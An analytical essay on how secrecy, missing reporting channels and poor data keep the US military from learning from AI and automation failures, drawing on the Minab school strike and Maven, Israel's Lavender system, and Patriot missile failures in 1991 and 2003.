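The AI office may not know everywhere the department uses AI. Its officials counted 378 uses in February 2026 and told GAO that the true number was probably higher. Someone who finds a fault in a widely used model would therefore have no complete list of people to warn.

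Some of these problems already existed in November 2024, when the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the department's AI office was late in producing its AI policy. The delay left people elsewhere in the department unsure of the office's responsibilities and caused confusion between the office and the department's chief information officer. Someone with a fault to report could reasonably have wondered which of the two to tell.

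In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and by late November the Pentagon had renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's new website lists only two officials, its head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy, Andy Mapes, while earlier versions listed more. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System. An anonymous source said that the director appointed in the summer no longer held the post and that several other senior jobs were vacant.

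Stanley said that the office's existing programmes would continue without interruption, and Maven's users can presumably find its managers through internal directories. The missing names matter more to people outside the department. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI company, told Vincent that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". A small supplier that finds a fault in how its software works with Maven may not know whom to call. If the posts are vacant, the problem is worse, because nobody has clear responsibility for acting on a fault report.

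### Why people may not report failures

There is little direct evidence on why military personnel keep quiet about AI failures, but they have some obvious reasons to. The analyst who wrote the report on the Chinese ship had trusted a chatbot and circulated its mistake. Anyone in that position might expect that disclosing the mistake would end their career. If the analyst had also put classified material into an unapproved tool, disclosure would have meant admitting a security violation. Civil aviation reduces this fear with confidential reporting.

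CNN's sources may have stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, but people who discuss secret operations with journalists also risk prosecution, so they would probably want anonymity even if their commanders welcomed fault reports. Some people do speak up. The four sailors who criticised the Navy's drone boat test in 2025, for example, did so in an official report.

A supplier that reports a fault in its own product may lose the next order to a competitor that has kept quiet about similar faults. It may also worry that the Pentagon will shut it out, as it did Anthropic. That dispute was over ethics rather than a fault report, however, so it is only weak evidence that a company would suffer for reporting its failures.

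Someone who wants to report a fault may have no suitable channel. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. If a reporting form exists only on an unclassified network, an analyst cannot use it to describe a classified failure. The analyst could leave out the secret details, but would have to judge what counts as secret and could be punished for a mistake. Telling a commanding officer is safer, but the information may go no further. The Marine Corps's answer is a single response about tools in general, so it does not prove that classified reporting channels are missing throughout the department.

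People also need to know what counts as an AI incident. Chatbots make so many small mistakes that nobody could report them all, and an analyst who corrects a wrong date in ten seconds has nothing useful to tell the rest of the armed forces. The incident with the Chinese ship clearly should be recorded, but an official could file it as an analyst's failure to check a source, without mentioning AI. Directive 3000.09 does not help, since it covers only weapons.

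One workable rule would be to report any wrong output that somebody acted on, or would have acted on if a colleague had not stepped in, regardless of who was to blame. Without a common rule, commands that already follow different safety standards will probably count different things, so their totals would not be comparable. A command that reported honestly could also look worse than one that reported nothing.

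### The senators' request for an investigation

Within days of CNN's story, Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for an outside check on the Pentagon's handling of AI failures. They are their party's senior members on the Senate's intelligence committee, armed services committee and defence spending subcommittee, respectively. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, asking them to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine two incidents. These were the aborted boarding and a strike on Minab in Iran, in which a targeting platform had reportedly used outdated geographical data.

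The senators also wanted investigators to find out whether the armed forces had concealed other significant failures of AI-enabled targeting. This may be the most useful part of the request. The public knows about the Chinese ship because four people talked to CNN, but journalists' sources are an unreliable way to count failures because they are more likely to mention a dramatic incident than a routine one that happens every week. An inspector general could ask every command the same questions and look for errors that several commands share.

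In the letter, the senators blamed haste more than secrecy. They wrote that the agencies had put rapid adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance, and they criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 presidential directive on the use of AI in national security. Hegseth had presented his January strategy as a way to remove bureaucratic barriers so that the United States would lead in military AI. The two sides might still agree on the need for fault reports. A department that wants to adopt AI quickly has good reason to collect reports of errors quickly too, since commands that are not warned of an error may repeat it.

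Inspectors general are well placed to investigate because they have staff with security clearances and work inside the departments they examine. The Pentagon's inspector general had already said in 2024 that it expected to do more work on AI. But inspectors general's reports can be classified, so the senators asked for greater public disclosure of their findings.

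## Investigations whose findings are withheld

Senators asked inspectors general to examine the strike on Minab, which the Pentagon had already investigated. An American general delivered findings in April 2026, but the Pentagon did not publish them.

### The strike on the school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Both girls and boys studied there, though news reports often call it a girls' school. The school stands beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base and was once part of it. The New York Times (2026) found in satellite images that by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base. The images also showed three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls.

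Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The lowest is the Minab prosecutor's final count, which Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) breaks down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165, while Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. The New York Times reported at least 175, citing Iranian officials, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put the total at about 180. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182. The prosecutor's count is probably the most reliable because it is itemised and later than most of the others, but it comes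 from an official of a country at war with the United States.

### The investigation

The military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the school site, according to an American official quoted by the Associated Press (2026). On 11 March The New York Times described the preliminary findings of a military investigation. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war, had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that still labelled the school as a military target. Investigators did not yet know why nobody had double-checked the data. President Trump had blamed Iran, and officials who had reviewed the findings expressed unease.

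The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation under a general from outside CENTCOM. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, said the investigation was "coming to an end". *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that on 13 July more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified version and a plan to prevent a repetition. A Pentagon official answered that the investigation was still under way.

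In July, Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the Pentagon had also skipped a standard review. Analysts normally assess a significant strike in three phases. They finished the first two, which answer basic questions such as whether the missile hit the intended target, within a week. In the third, analysts, typically from the DIA, study all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence to work out what happened. Three sources said that nobody had ordered this phase by early July and that they knew of no precedent for omitting it after such a strike.

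An American official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third phase, because agencies involved in the strike should not investigate it. The concern is reasonable, since the DIA had supplied the faulty data. But one of CNN's sources said that the two could have run at the same time, with the DIA's review serving as evidence.

CENTCOM's handling of the interviews did more to obstruct learning. According to the sources, the command "locked down" what service members had told investigators so that only a handful of officers could read it, although the statements could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran. Investigators have good reason to protect witness statements, because witnesses may change their accounts after reading one another's. But CENTCOM could have warned commanders about old entries in the target data without quoting anyone.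 The published accounts do not show whether it did.

One source said the Pentagon was in "damage control". In 2025 a third-phase DIA analysis had undermined Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and Hegseth and the White House were furious. The agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. Leaders who remembered this had a motive to avoid another DIA analysis. The American official gave CNN a different reason for the delay since April, saying the failures went back years, involved several layers of possible mistakes and needed further examination.

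Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran went further and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. According to Crust News, the mission considered the school "clearly identifiable" and the failure to update the database worse than negligence. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible. Outsiders can judge from satellite images whether a building looks like a school, but they have much less evidence about who in the armed forces knew the data was old. A finding that goes beyond negligence depends heavily on that evidence.

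On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the Pentagon's report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, although it had been nearly complete for months. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) quotes a policy analyst who suggested that the administration did not want to remind voters of the dead children. By early December there was no sign that the Pentagon had released the report.

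A delay that depends on an election date has no obvious connection with national security. The White House order does not let officials classify information to prevent embarrassment, but the Pentagon can still withhold unclassified findings by saying that the investigation is unfinished.

### Three claims about AI

People have given three explanations for the strike: that a stale database was to blame, that targeting software passed the error on, and that officials relied too much on AI. All three could be true, but the evidence for the database explanation is much stronger.

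The claim about the database comes from people briefed on the military's preliminary findings, and sources who spoke to Reuters and CNN also blamed outdated intelligence. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, summarises Bloomberg's September investigation. Bloomberg reported that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, so the correction never reached the people choosing targets. The Decoder reports that a DIA spokesperson did not directly address the flaws in the agency's databases and pointed instead to its analysts' thorough work.

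All of this could have happened without AI. Officials told The New York Times in March that investigators had examined whether AI models were to blame, but that the mistake was more likely an ordinary human error. Stale data may not fully explain the strike either. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's report that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources said that senior commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", which would mean that the system for spotting old data worked.

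The software that allegedly passed the error on is Palantir's Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that a user can select a target that AI has detected, compare the available weapons and order the strike. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets in Iran. Klare also mentions a claim that the school got onto an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision, but calls AI's part in the strike unclear.

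Bloomberg's sources said that some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that people have missed. This suggests that Maven could have had such a check earlier, but it is not an admission of fault, because a sensible company may improve a product after an accident it did not cause.

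Bloomberg's account seems to conflict with CNN's, since one describes software that failed to warn and the other describes warnings that commanders ignored. Both could be accurate if the warnings appeared in one program and Maven did not repeat them. Engineers would then need to connect the two programs. But if the staff using Maven had already seen the warnings, connecting the programs better would achieve little, and the Pentagon would need to make the warnings harder for commanders to bypass.

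Anthropic's model Claude works with Maven, but Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts. These general figures do not help much to explain what happened at Minab, where the problem was apparently an old label on a building, so the software need not have misread any image.

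According to Bloomberg, officials involved in the Pentagon's review said that officials had relied too much on AI. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and with Maven, staff spent minutes on target lists that had once taken hours. The claim of overreliance is compatible with the "human error" that officials described in March, because trusting a program too much is a human error. Investigators may also have changed their minds as they learned more.

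Staff cuts are a rival explanation. Bloomberg found that CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no specialist in civilian harm had reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon's wider centre for protecting civilians went from 40 staff to nine during 2025 and scrapped its database of civilian harm records. A specialist might have noticed the playground whether or not anyone used AI. Press summaries do not show how much weight investigators gave to each cause, though the full report might.

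The Pentagon has not publicly taken a position on any of the three claims. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that when reporters asked in March whether AI had played a role, Hegseth's office referred them to CENTCOM, which declined to comment because of the investigation. A Pentagon spokesperson gave Bloomberg a similar answer in September.

### Whether the same faults remain elsewhere

The findings matter beyond CENTCOM because the DIA also has analysts at other combatant commands, which presumably use its main database too. The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the agency, which had concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea. If the entry for Minab became outdated because analysts had more urgent work, entries for low-priority sites in other regions may be outdated too. The public does not know whether anyone has checked them.

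Maven is also in wide use. Air Force Times reported that the Pentagon wanted every branch of the armed forces to adopt it by September 2026. Palantir's new functions could help these users, but it is unclear who has received them or whether the functions would have caught the error at Minab. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon has since announced another AI initiative, for software agents. If investigators did find that officers relied too much on Maven, the people designing the new system should read that finding before they finish.

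The Pentagon may have corrected all of this privately, but CNN's sources give some reason for doubt. They said that the Pentagon and CENTCOM had begun to use classification powers normally reserved for highly sensitive material to restrict even basic information that the services used to share. "I've never seen it used on stuff like this," one of them said. The reported restrictions are stronger evidence than the delay in publication that secrecy is blocking the exchange of lessons, because they affect people who hold clearances and run operations.

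Publication would not guarantee a correction either. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after the CIA mistook the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Old maps contributed to the error, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. CIA director George Tenet told a congressional committee that year that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were spread thin, so the armed forces had access to that lesson for 27 years before Minab.

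### *United States v. Reynolds* and the state secrets privilege

Relatives of people killed in a military accident can ask a court to order the release of the findings. In the United States, the government can resist by claiming the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence from a lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a case about an aircraft accident.

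On 6 October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, during a flight to test secret electronic equipment. Nine of the 13 people on board died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the survivors' statements. The Air Force replied that handing them over would harm national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. The trial judge ordered the government to show him the documents in private. When it refused, he ruled for the widows, and an appeals court agreed.

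The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. It held that the head of the department must claim the privilege formally, after personally considering the matter. A judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military secrets. The more the plaintiffs need the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim. But if the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the privilege applies however great the need. The Air Force had offered to let the surviving crew testify, so the Court thought the widows could manage without the report. It upheld the privilege without reading the document, and the widows later settled.

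The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and Judy Palya Loether, whose father had died in the crash, found it in 2000. The investigators had concluded that the aircraft was not safe to fly. Maintenance crews had not installed the heat shields that Air Force orders required to protect against engine fires. The investigators also criticised the crew's actions and the lack of an emergency briefing for the civilians. They wrote very little about the secret equipment.

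The families went back to court, arguing that the Air Force had deceived the judges to hide its negligence. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher made a similar case in *In the Name of National Security* (2006). A federal appeals court rejected the families' argument in *Herring v. United States* (2005). The court reasoned that the Air Force had never clearly stated that the report described the secret equipment, and that its claim could honestly have referred to the workings of the B-29 itself, which were of military interest in the early Cold War.

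The appeals court applied a demanding test for reopening an old judgment, so its ruling does not establish that releasing the report would have done any harm. Even if the Air Force was sincere about the need for secrecy, it could have removed the technical details and told the widows about the heat shields. A judge who read the report in private could have suggested this.

*Reynolds* is better evidence about accountability than about learning. Secrecy kept the cause of the crash from the families, but there is little reason to think it kept the mechanics from knowing. The Air Force had ordered the heat shields before the crash, so the people who maintained its B-29s already had the instructions.

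The US government could claim the privilege over the Pentagon's report on the Minab strike if an American judge let a lawsuit over the strike proceed. Press TV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026), from Iranian state media, reports that Iran has taken the strike to court. The American case may well fail before the privilege comes up, because the federal law that allows people to sue the government for negligence excludes injuries abroad and claims arising from combat in wartime. European courts have little power to make the Pentagon hand over documents.

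### Israel's Lavender system

Public knowledge of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, comes mainly from people who used it. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. They said that Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to armed groups, and had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants at its peak. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mostly to check that the person was a man. The officers said the army had approved this use of Lavender after checking a sample of several hundred names by hand, and knew that the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time.

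The Israeli military told The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The Guardian later reported on a 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence colonel described using machine learning to find new members of Hamas. The talk casts doubt on the denial, although the colonel may have been describing a different tool.

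Part of the disagreement may be over words, since a program that cross-references sources could also be used to rank people. The claims about supervision are harder to reconcile. Six officers with similar accounts are better evidence than a single leaker, but outsiders cannot question them or see the sample behind the 10 percent figure. That figure also depends on what the checkers counted as a mistake. For example, they could have counted a police officer with ties to Hamas as either a correct identification or an error. The military gave no error rate of its own in its reply.

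## Lessons that arrived too late or not at all: the Patriot missile

Outsiders can study the Patriot, the US Army's air-defence system, far more closely than Lavender, because American and British investigators published unclassified reports on its failures in two wars. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and eight launchers. According to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, it has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it operates as an autonomous system and fires unless an operator stops it.

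### The clock fault at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base never fired at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the battery's computer converted time.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched the system on, and stored the count as a whole number. To predict where a Scud would be next, the computer had to convert that count to seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. In binary, one tenth is 0.000110011001100…, which repeats forever, just as one third does in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut off the rest and used a value slightly below one tenth.

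GAO's figures imply that the clock lost about 0.0000000954 seconds with each tick. That is harmless for an hour or two, but in 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times and the errors add up to 0.3433 seconds.

The computer used the converted time to place the "range gate", the window of sky where the radar looks for a target after first detecting it. A Scud travels at roughly 2,000 metres a second in GAO's calculation, so an error of 0.3433 seconds moved the window by 687 metres.

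| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials told GAO that a Patriot cannot track a Scud once the window has shifted by 50 percent, which happens after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its window had shifted at least five times as far. The radar looked in the wrong place, found nothing and dropped the target.

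On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software, received data that Israeli commanders had recorded from their own Patriots. The data showed that the window shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of operation. The office corrected the calculation and released new software on 16 February. On 21 February it told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the window and that a software change was coming, but it did not specify how long a run time would be a problem. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

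The crew could have avoided the fault without new software. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so an instruction to restart every few hours would have been enough. The project office could have given that instruction and worked out the 20-hour limit from the Israeli figures by simple proportion, but it did neither because officials assumed that nobody would run a Patriot for that long. The Army had designed the system to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place, but in the Gulf it put the batteries in permanent positions. Officials could have found out that their assumption was wrong by telephoning the battalions.

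Secrecy explains very little of this. Israel shared its warning with the United States, and the engineers had a fix within five days. Army officials said the fix took ten days to deliver because air and ground transport was hard to arrange in wartime. They said they had left out an exact time limit because they thought more detailed guidance unnecessary. They did not cite the limit's usefulness to Iraq, which might have saved its Scuds for batteries that had been running for days. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) points to an earlier cause, a disconnect between the Army's crews and the contractors who wrote the software.

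Poor data did more damage than secrecy. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders decided against using portable ones because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. That fear was reasonable for crews that expected a Scud at any moment, but the decision left the Army relying on Israeli recordings to find a fault in its own weapon. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), written by a panel of physicists, found that Israeli units attached recorders in only a few cases, late in the war.

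### Theodore Postol and the success rate

The lack of recordings also made it hard to establish how many Scuds the Patriot had stopped. The Army put its success rate at 96 percent in March 1991, 69 percent that May and 59 percent in April 1992. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in the winter 1991/92 issue of the journal *International Security* that the real figure must be much lower than the Army claimed. Israeli news reports recorded more damage after the Patriots arrived than before. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was hard to reconcile with a 96 percent success rate.

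Officials at Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, argued that Postol had based the article on classified material. He had access to secrets as a part-time government consultant, and had attended two classified briefings at Raytheon's headquarters. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Patriot Critic Says Pentagon Attempted to Intimidate Him*, he insisted that he had used only public videotape and newspaper stories. In March 1992 an investigator from the Defense Investigative Service, a Pentagon agency, came to his office and told him that the article was "classified" and that he could lose his security clearance if he discussed his findings in public.

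Postol discussed them anyway, before a House committee in April. A week later the Pentagon dropped the case, saying it could not determine whether he had drawn on classified information or his own knowledge of physics. An Army spokesman "emphatically" denied that the Army had tried to intimidate him, but added that it had not called him "completely blameless". The committee's chairman, John Conyers, accused the Pentagon of using classification to suppress public debate.

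A security clearance can evidently handicap a critic. A physicist who had never attended a secret briefing could have published the same argument without giving investigators much to look into. The Army had real secrets to protect, such as how debris from a Scud breaking up in flight confused the Patriot's radar. But in the Monitor's account, officials did not identify any particular secret in the article.

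Later reviews agreed that the Army's evidence was weak. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* found a strong case for hits on only 9 percent of the Scud warheads Patriots engaged. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) also found strong evidence of success, such as Patriot fragments embedded in a disabled Scud, in about 9 percent of cases, and weaker evidence in another 16 percent. A Patriot could have destroyed a warhead without leaving good evidence, so these figures are not estimates of the true success rate.

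The committee described how the Army got its higher numbers. One engineer spent 24 days examining impact sites in Saudi Arabia, often after people had filled in the craters. If nobody had found damage from a warhead, he assumed that a Patriot had destroyed it in the air. The Patriot's computer was no more reliable, since it could record a "probable kill" when the interceptor exploded at up to six times the distance required. Most of the officials who assessed the results came from the office that ran the Patriot programme, and the Army paid Raytheon $520,000 to help them.

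Reviewers disagreed about Postol's own evidence. He and his colleague George Lewis had then studied television footage of Patriots exploding near Scuds. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) reported experts' view that the footage could not show how many Scuds the Patriots had hit. News cameras took 30 frames a second, and the two missiles could move up to 70 metres relative to each other between frames. But GAO did not do its own technical analysis of the videos.

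The physicists' panel studied Postol and Lewis's method and largely upheld it. The footage was too coarse to distinguish a hit from a narrow miss, but Postol and Lewis counted a clear miss only when the Patriot exploded at least as far from its target as a Scud travels in three frames. At typical speeds that is around 200 metres, and a Patriot had to explode within about 10 metres to destroy a Scud. They counted 26 to 28 failures in the 27 to 29 engagements they could score, whereas the Army admitted to only 18 failures in all 44. Sullivan and colleagues called this an absolute contradiction, although one member of the panel doubted whether Postol and Lewis had always identified the warhead correctly. Raytheon's Robert Stein and his co-authors objected in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* that the pair's criteria for success virtually guaranteed a verdict of failure.

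Secrecy prolonged this dispute. Finding where the two counts diverged required comparing them Scud by Scud, but the Army's individual scores were still classified in 1999. In 1994 the American Physical Society offered to do a joint study with access to the classified data. The Pentagon declined, saying that another review would not add significantly to what it knew. The panel thought that releasing the individual scores would be a useful first step. The war was over and the Scuds were obsolete, so it is hard to see how the scores could have helped an enemy very much.

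Even so, poor data was a larger problem than secrecy, because declassification could not have supplied recordings that nobody had made. Secrecy also did not keep the criticism from the Army. Its generals attended the public hearing in 1992 and told the committee that the Patriot had delivered "a miracle performance".

### The aircraft shot down in 2003

Hawley recalls that the Army, believing in that performance, left the Gulf War "very full of itself" about the Patriot and came to trust its automatic mode too much. Even a good record against Scuds would have been poor evidence for this trust, because it would not have shown that the Patriot could tell an enemy missile from a friendly aircraft. Soldiers had already reported close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991, though Hawley calls these reports anecdotal.

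During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. Both of the Tornado's crew died.

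Commanders then put their launchers on standby, so that somebody would have to take a second look before a Patriot could fire. On 2 April, according to Hawley, electromagnetic interference between radars produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready", meaning only that it should prepare. But the battery was in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher became available. Hawley thinks the interceptor searched for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

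*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation for the Texas television station CBS 11, gives a somewhat different version. Its unnamed Army sources said that the radar had displayed White's aircraft itself as a missile. They also said that screens at a second battery, about 100 miles to the south, had shown White's lead aircraft as a missile. The officers there had orders to launch, but they had more time, checked the flight data and held their fire.

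Investigators may never settle which version is right. Riggs reports that none of the electronic data recorders in White's case was working, and that soldiers had often complained of breakdowns and a shortage of spare parts. The Army had known since 1991 how much it could lose by not recording what a Patriot did.

### The British and American reports

The two governments published very different amounts about these accidents. In May 2004 the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarised the Royal Air Force's inquiry in six pages. The inquiry listed eight contributory factors. One was a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment, most likely a power failure that did not show up in the cockpit. Five of the others concerned the Patriot:

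- The Army had programmed the computer to recognise anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so the criteria were much broader than the threat from Iraq required.
- The rules for firing in self-defence were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.
- The Army had trained crews to fire early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.
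- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about other aircraft in the area.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal.

US Central Command released its own finding on the same day. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's equipment and found that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures. Both findings are compatible with the British account, but someone who read only the American account would have little idea that the Patriot needed changing.

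The F/A-18 findings took longer. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command released them more than 20 months after the accident because its commander had asked for a review. Central Command would not punish anyone, although Hawley says an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order. Ricks also notes, in a passage preserved in the AI Incident Database, that the public summary did not explain how the operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile.

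The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Defense Secretary, classified its full report on the Patriot and published about three pages of findings. Its task force blamed three weaknesses. The encrypted identification signal, called Mode IV, had performed very poorly. Patriot batteries received too little information from other radars and aircraft. The system was also largely automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This approach might suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights, so even a very rare error was likely to kill somebody.

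This lesson is valuable to anyone who builds an automated weapon, and the board published it without revealing much to an enemy. But its summary omits the false tracks, the radar interference and the misunderstood order to make the launchers ready, so a reader learns that crews needed more control over the system but not how they lost it. The comparison with the British document is slightly unfair, because the board was reviewing the Patriot's whole performance in the war, including its success against Iraqi missiles, while the British were explaining one crash.

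There were good reasons to keep some details secret. An enemy who knew when Mode IV failed could predict which friendly aircraft the Patriots might attack, and one who knew what kind of interference created false tracks could try to create more of them. But these reasons don't apply to everything the Americans left out. The British document mentions, without giving frequencies or codes, that some failures of the identification equipment might not show in the cockpit, which other pilots needed to know.

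A more recent Navy case also suggests that the Army could have published more. After the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024, the Navy released a 152-page investigation within about a year, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The investigation described a series of mistakes in the minutes before the shot and a longer history of rushed training and failed equipment.

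Secrecy was much less of an obstacle between the investigators. The British board had access to witness statements from American personnel and praised the US Army's "excellent co-operation". It recommended sending its full report to the American investigators and having British liaison officers follow up on what the Americans did next. The Defense Science Board's task force heard from the Army, the Air Force, the Navy and the manufacturers. One of its briefings was titled "Ban on Data In and Out of Theater", so restrictions on moving data may have caused trouble during the war, but the public summary does not describe them.

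### What the Army already knew

People inside the armed forces already knew about much of what went wrong in 2003. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode IV's failure was "not exactly a surprise", because it had performed badly in many training exercises. The task force was puzzled that nobody had found enough support to fix it thoroughly. Cleared officials had evidently noticed and reported this fault years earlier, so secrecy is a poor explanation for why they didn't correct it.

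Hawley makes a similar case about the automatic mode. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be an enemy. The Patriot works lower, among friendly aircraft, and studies that Hawley worked on before the Army fielded it in 1984 suggested that the mode's rules could not reliably handle ambiguous targets. The Army at first told crews not to use the mode. It reversed that policy in 1991, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct every step of an interception.

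In 1992 Hawley wrote an internal paper warning about overreliance on automation, and discussed his concerns with the people who developed the system and its training, without success. Operational tests between the two wars produced some of the same kinds of incidents that killed people in 2003. Meanwhile the Army reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews. After the shootings, a senior member of the Army's investigating team read the 1992 paper and told Hawley that it had "predicted everything that happened".

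Other evidence supports Hawley's account of his ignored warning, though he might be expected to exaggerate how clear it was. In a July 2003 briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that the officers who controlled Patriot batteries had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". The British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised the training.

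In one important case, the Army did fail to share information. Before the invasion, a Patriot battery in Jordan saw false missile tracks on its screens. According to an internal Army briefing quoted by Riggs, the Army did not share this experience with Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and doing so could have minimised the problem. Somebody had posted the briefing on a public website by mistake. The quoted passages do not explain why the Army did not share the information. Officers may have been protecting details of the deployment in Jordan, or they may not have thought to tell anyone.

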